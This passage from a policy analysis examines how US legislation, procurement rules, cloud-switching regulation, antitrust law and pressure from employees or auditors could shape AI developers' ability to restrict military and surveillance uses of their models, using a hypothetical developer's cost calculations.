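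The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the clearest test of a board that didn't answer to investors, although the dispute was not about a usage restriction. OpenAI's directors, who had no duty to increase profits, dismissed him, and Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff campaigned against the decision. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but OpenAI could hardly have continued without the staff and investors who opposed them.

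Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured investors and clients at the time that the same thing couldn't happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen. Non-voting shares wouldn't rule it out, because an investor that also supplies computing can threaten the company without a vote.

In October 2025 OpenAI's non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation. It kept the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company, which gives it more formal control over that company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. But it also received a stake of about 26%, so it gains when Microsoft sells more of OpenAI's models. The foundation is not publicly known to have objected in April 2026, when OpenAI gave up what remained of the AGI clause.

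## What law and joint action can do

A law that bans a use of AI also removes that use from every contract that permits "any lawful use". If Congress banned a form of surveillance, the ban would bind the Pentagon whether it used a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and no developer would have to risk its business to enforce it. Other laws could leave the decision with the developer and reduce what it loses by refusing. Developers can also act together, though US antitrust law makes that risky.

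### Limits on military force

On 8 June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both senior Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of AI, but it would prohibit three uses unless another statute allowed them: deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, tracking people in the United States without a warrant, and applying lethal force through autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

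Two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely follows Coons and Reed's bill.

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a congressional analyst who reads it as requiring less than manual control, so that a person could assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The bill from Coons and Reed sorts weapons into two levels of human judgment, but it defines each level by how dangerous a malfunction would be, not by what the person has to do. The committee's draft is more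 specific. According to Liang, it would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Those records could later show that an officer had approved hundreds of strikes at a few seconds each, but none of the requirements Liang lists would give the officer more time.

The bills also differ on software that only recommends targets. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That definition would not cover a model in a data centre that draws up a list for an officer to approve. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would cover it, because its design rules extend to systems that "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets".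 The House draft of the NDAA also covers such software but leaves the Pentagon to write the guidelines, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility" but does not define "appropriate".

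A strict rule could also lead to more deaths if an unsupervised system made fewer mistakes than a supervised one. Coons and Reed's bill allows for this by letting a weapon that nobody continuously monitors skip its review process if the defense secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives, and no congressional defense committee objects within 30 days. The prohibition on lethal force without human judgment would still apply. Even Amodei thinks that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could let detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that it would have to reconsider them as the technology improves.

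The main advantage of a statute is that the Pentagon can't rewrite it. On 5 June President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, one of the policies that OpenAI's contractual limits depend on. Under the law Congress passed for the previous fiscal year, the Pentagon may still waive the directive, but it must tell the defence committees within 30 days and explain why. The House draft would also require the Pentagon to update the directive within a year and to identify the commanders responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft would set a minimum standard for any new directive.

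### A surveillance ban with an exception

The surveillance clause from Coons and Reed would bar the Pentagon from using AI, without a warrant based on probable cause, to monitor, track, profile or target anyone "reasonably believed to be in the United States". The ban would apply "regardless of the origin of the data used", which seems to forbid a Pentagon office from using purchased phone records to find out who attended a protest.

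But the clause ends with an exception for "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying and analysing commercial data is already legal, the Pentagon could argue that the exception covers the protest search. The ban would then forbid only what other laws already forbid, the same weakness critics found in OpenAI's contract. A court might reject that argument, since judges try not to read a law so that part of it is pointless. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the laws it means to exempt.

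Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's draft as a ban on using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, but Liang notes that the draft's protections are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

Even a tightly worded clause would bind only the defense secretary, so it would not stop a police force from buying the tracking service that Larkspur's cloud provider wants to sell. People under secret surveillance would also struggle to enforce it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. A developer that can see how the military uses its model might be the only outsider able to notice a breach, so a statute works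 better if developers can still see some of that use.

### Where the defence bill stands

Disputes largely unrelated to military AI have delayed the limits on it. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the NDAA because they opposed the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed. Eight days later the House passed its own version by 219 to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported.

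Congressional staff began reconciling the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in September, although the full Senate had never voted. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called enactment likely but expected no floor vote before December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that negotiators had finalised the package and might release it within days. Until they release it, nobody outside the talks can tell whether it still contains the limits on weapons and surveillance. If it does not, the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, can try again next year.

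### Protection for a company that refuses

The Constitution already gives government contractors some protection from retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for Wabaunsee County in Kansas and often criticised the county's commissioners, who ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment can protect such a contractor, much as it protects a public employee. The contractor must show that his speech was a substantial reason for the decision. The government can still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a buyer outweigh his interest in speaking.

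The doctrine has two large gaps for a developer. First, the Court limited its decision to existing contracts, so it did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection. Second, Umbehr's claim rested on what he said. A developer that publicly criticises a government and also refuses a contract term has to prove that the criticism caused the punishment, and Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed on that point about Anthropic. If Larkspur refuses a term without saying anything publicly, it may have no protected speech on which to base a claim.

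Representative Sam Liccardo tried to close the second gap with an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have barred federal agencies from blacklisting a company for declining to deploy a high-risk product. The committee rejected it 25 to 16 along party lines, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*.

A rule that let a security agency end its own contract with a developer, but not drive away the agency's other contractors, would greatly help a developer that stands to lose much more than the contract. Suppose the agency's contract earns Larkspur $50 million a year after costs, and sales to the other contractors earn it $1 billion. If Larkspur is sure that refusing will cost it both for a year, it will keep a restriction only if the restriction is worth more than $1.05 billion. Under the rule, that figure would fall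 to $50 million. The agency could still buy from someone else, so the rule would not weaken the strongest part of the Pentagon's case.

Congress could also narrow the power to designate a supply-chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, discusses how the D.C. Circuit's reading might apply to a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatened to shut off a service because the government hadn't paid. Neither act resembles sabotage, but each supplier arguably has a means of interfering with military work. Congress could exclude limits the supplier disclosed before signing from the definition of "manipulation" while still covering hidden changes to a model.

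Earlier notice would help too. Section 4713 ordinarily gives a supplier a chance to respond before the government excludes it, but officials can postpone this when they consider the matter urgent. The D.C. Circuit accepted the claim of urgency because the Iran war began within days of the dispute. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, so hearing Anthropic first would probably have done it little harm. Congress could let officials postpone notice only when the government also stops using the product at once.

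### The GSA's contract clause

Procurement rules can determine, before any negotiation, whether a developer may restrict how a government uses its system. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts through which many US agencies buy, drafted a standard clause for AI systems. The draft would have required suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, extending the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. The GSA published a revised draft in June. The final text, published on 28 September, applies to solicitations issued since 19 October.

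Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes how the GSA narrowed the clause as industry objected. The June draft applied whenever a language model processed government data, even if a contractor used the model only incidentally. The final clause applies only if the model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It generally excludes a contractor's internal tools. The GSA also stopped dividing suppliers into four roles and now bases their duties on what they do and which data they handle.

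It is unclear whether the clause still includes the lawful-use requirement. Legal 500 lists the main changes as scope, intellectual property, subcontractors and compliance, and doesn't mention removing the requirement. The clause still sets standards for how a system performs, which could in principle limit refusals. Even if the GSA dropped the requirement, Hegseth's January order still covers the Pentagon's contracts. The GSA adopted the clause as an exception to its normal regulations and has yet to hold a formal rulemaking, where either side could reopen the question.

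The rest of the clause is a good example of a customer restricting its supplier. It bars suppliers from using government data to train models for unrelated purposes, and it requires them to delete the data securely, let the government move it elsewhere, and report serious security incidents within 72 hours. The government got these promises by writing one clause for everyone who wants its business. Larkspur might want the same promises from its own model supplier and have no way to get them.

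The portability rule also makes the government less dependent on any one developer. Trump's June memo does too, because it gave security agencies 120 days to revise their procurement rules so that they can quickly adopt models from several suppliers. Less dependence could make an agency more tolerant of one supplier's limits, but also more willing to punish the supplier.

### Rules on switching clouds

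The European Union's Data Act is the most direct attempt to make leaving a cloud provider easier. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025 to providers that serve customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching, including for transferring the data out.

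These rules would change little for a developer with long minimum commitments, because the Act does not treat an early-termination penalty as a switching charge. If Anthropic left Amazon, free data transfer would save it very little compared with the $110 billion it has promised to spend. The Act also doesn't ensure that another provider has spare chips. And it gives rights to customers who want to leave, but a developer that restricts its provider is more likely to worry that the provider will end the relationship.

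The Act could help indirectly by making it easier for the developer's customers to switch clouds. When Larkspur sold through three clouds, losing one would have cost it $250 million if half of the affected customers had moved to another cloud. If three-quarters had moved, the loss would have been $125 million. With less to lose, Larkspur could refuse more of what any one provider asked.

In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that competition in cloud services was not working well, that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK customers' spending, and that few customers switched providers. But it did not object to committed-spend discounts, the closest thing in its inquiry to Anthropic's minimum commitments. It imposed no remedy and instead recommended a follow-up investigation into whether to give Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would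 let the authority set rules for each company's conduct. A designation could lead to lower transfer fees or better compatibility between clouds, but it would not by itself cancel a contract.

A rule aimed at retaliation might instead forbid a large provider to cut a developer's capacity or remove its model from the marketplace without giving a reason and several months' notice. That would give developers a legal right to the wind-down term that Larkspur wanted in its contract. The provider could fairly object that it needs to remove unsafe models quickly, so the rule would need a safety exception, and someone other than the provider would have to judge whether it applied.

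### Common restrictions and antitrust

A joint restriction deals with the substitution argument, because a developer has less reason to give way when rivals won't take its place. With Larkspur's earlier figures of $500 million for harm prevented and $100 million for reputation, its ban is worth

V = $500 million × (1 − s) + $100 million

where s is again the chance that a rival supplies the service anyway. This equals the $450 million that Larkspur expects to lose by refusing when s is 0.3. Suppose all of Larkspur's rivals but one join the restriction, and the outsider has a 30% chance of agreeing to supply the service. Larkspur then just breaks even. With two such outsiders, s is 0.51, the ban is worth only $345 million, and Larkspur drops it. A joint restriction therefore has to include nearly everyone, unless it also makes retaliation less likely. It might do so, since a partner that punished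 every developer at once would have no model left to use.

In the United States, an agreement among competitors not to serve a customer may be an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is an especially difficult precedent for developers. Engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because that argument should be made to Congress. Developers who agreed not to loosen their rules to win customers would be relying on a similar argument.

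In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., had stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay. The Supreme Court held that this was an illegal boycott even though the customer was a government and the lawyers claimed a public purpose. Developers who jointly refused surveillance work could argue that they would gain no money by refusing. The Court had protected a politically motivated boycott in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), but the boycotters there were mainly customers seeking equal rights, not rival sellers. It is unclear which precedent a court would follow.

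Developers that jointly restrict a government face a greater antitrust risk because that same government could prosecute them. The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve voluntary agreements among companies and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. But a government would be very unlikely to approve an agreement to refuse its own requests.

Developers have safer options. Each can publish its own restrictions and decide independently to keep them after seeing what the others do, because similar conduct is not illegal without an agreement. They can also lobby together for a law, and the courts protect that lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. Neither option binds anyone. A developer that hopes its rivals will refuse has to estimate s for itself, and after February 2026 it has good reason to choose a high estimate.

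### Employees, investors and outside auditors

Employees can put pressure on several developers at once with less antitrust risk, since they don't sell the models. Their leverage depends on how many would leave. If replacing a senior engineer costs Larkspur $3 million in hiring and delay, 150 departures would cost as much as the $450 million it expects to lose by refusing its provider. A few departures would hardly affect the decision, unless they prompted others to leave or made recruiting harder.

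The resignations at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, appear to have been few. Dennis reports that several scientists and engineers left over the company's military contracts, as the BBC revealed in October 2026. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, said that Google's oversight was not "sufficient or meaningful enough" for classified settings. Google replied that it reviews public contracts through a consistent process and lets staff raise concerns without retaliation. There is no public sign that Google changed its Pentagon agreement, which it had signed months before the BBC's report. The Maven protest, by contrast, came before Google had decided whether to renew that contract.

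Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, told Dennis that he admired the protesters but that their Google salaries let them take any position they liked. He meant this partly as a criticism, but it also explains why engineers can sometimes refuse when their employer can't. A well-paid engineer with savings and other offers depends less on Google than a developer does on its cloud provider.

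Investors have a different reason to favour common rules. An investor with shares in two rival developers may lose little if one refuses a contract and the other takes it, and might accept a restriction that applied to both. Amazon holds shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic's founders hold just over half the general vote, which limits the influence of ordinary shareholders.

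An outside auditor could make undisclosed exemptions riskier. If an auditor were certain to discover and publish Larkspur's exemption for its provider, the expected cost of granting it would rise from $60 million to $300 million, still less than the expected cost of refusing but much closer to it. The auditor would also need to avoid depending too heavily on any one developer. If eight developers paid equal shares into a common fund, each would provide 12.5% of the auditor's income from the scheme, below the 15% at which accountants' rules require extra precautions. An agreement to use the same auditor is also easier to defend in an antitrust case than an agreement to turn away the same customer.

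### Whether companies should act together

When one developer refuses the Pentagon, elected officials can still buy from seven or eight others. If all of them refuse together, a few executives whom voters can't remove have decided what a democracy's armed forces may do. The companies could also use this power outside surveillance and weapons, for example by jointly refusing to serve a tax authority or a regulator that wanted to inspect them. People who welcome a joint refusal they agree with should consider whether they would accept one they thought wrong.

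A common objection to relying on legislation is that it is too slow. Developers accepted "any lawful use" terms within months of Hegseth's January order, but by early December Congress had not enacted a limit in response. Members of Congress have been proposing a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons since at least 2023, even though the idea has support in both parties. A later law also can't undo surveillance that has already happened.

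The argument that lawmaking is too slow is stronger on some subjects than on others. Congress has not yet voted on whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased location data, so a developer that refuses such work isn't overruling a decision. But when the House committee rejected Liccardo's amendment, a majority voted against protecting companies that refuse, so developers can't fairly describe that result as delay.

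A joint restriction would be easier to justify if it covered only uses Congress had not addressed, and if each developer published its terms and could leave at any time. It could also end automatically once Congress passed a law on the use, even one permitting it. Developers might still refuse individually after that, but they could no longer justify acting together by pointing to the lack of a law.
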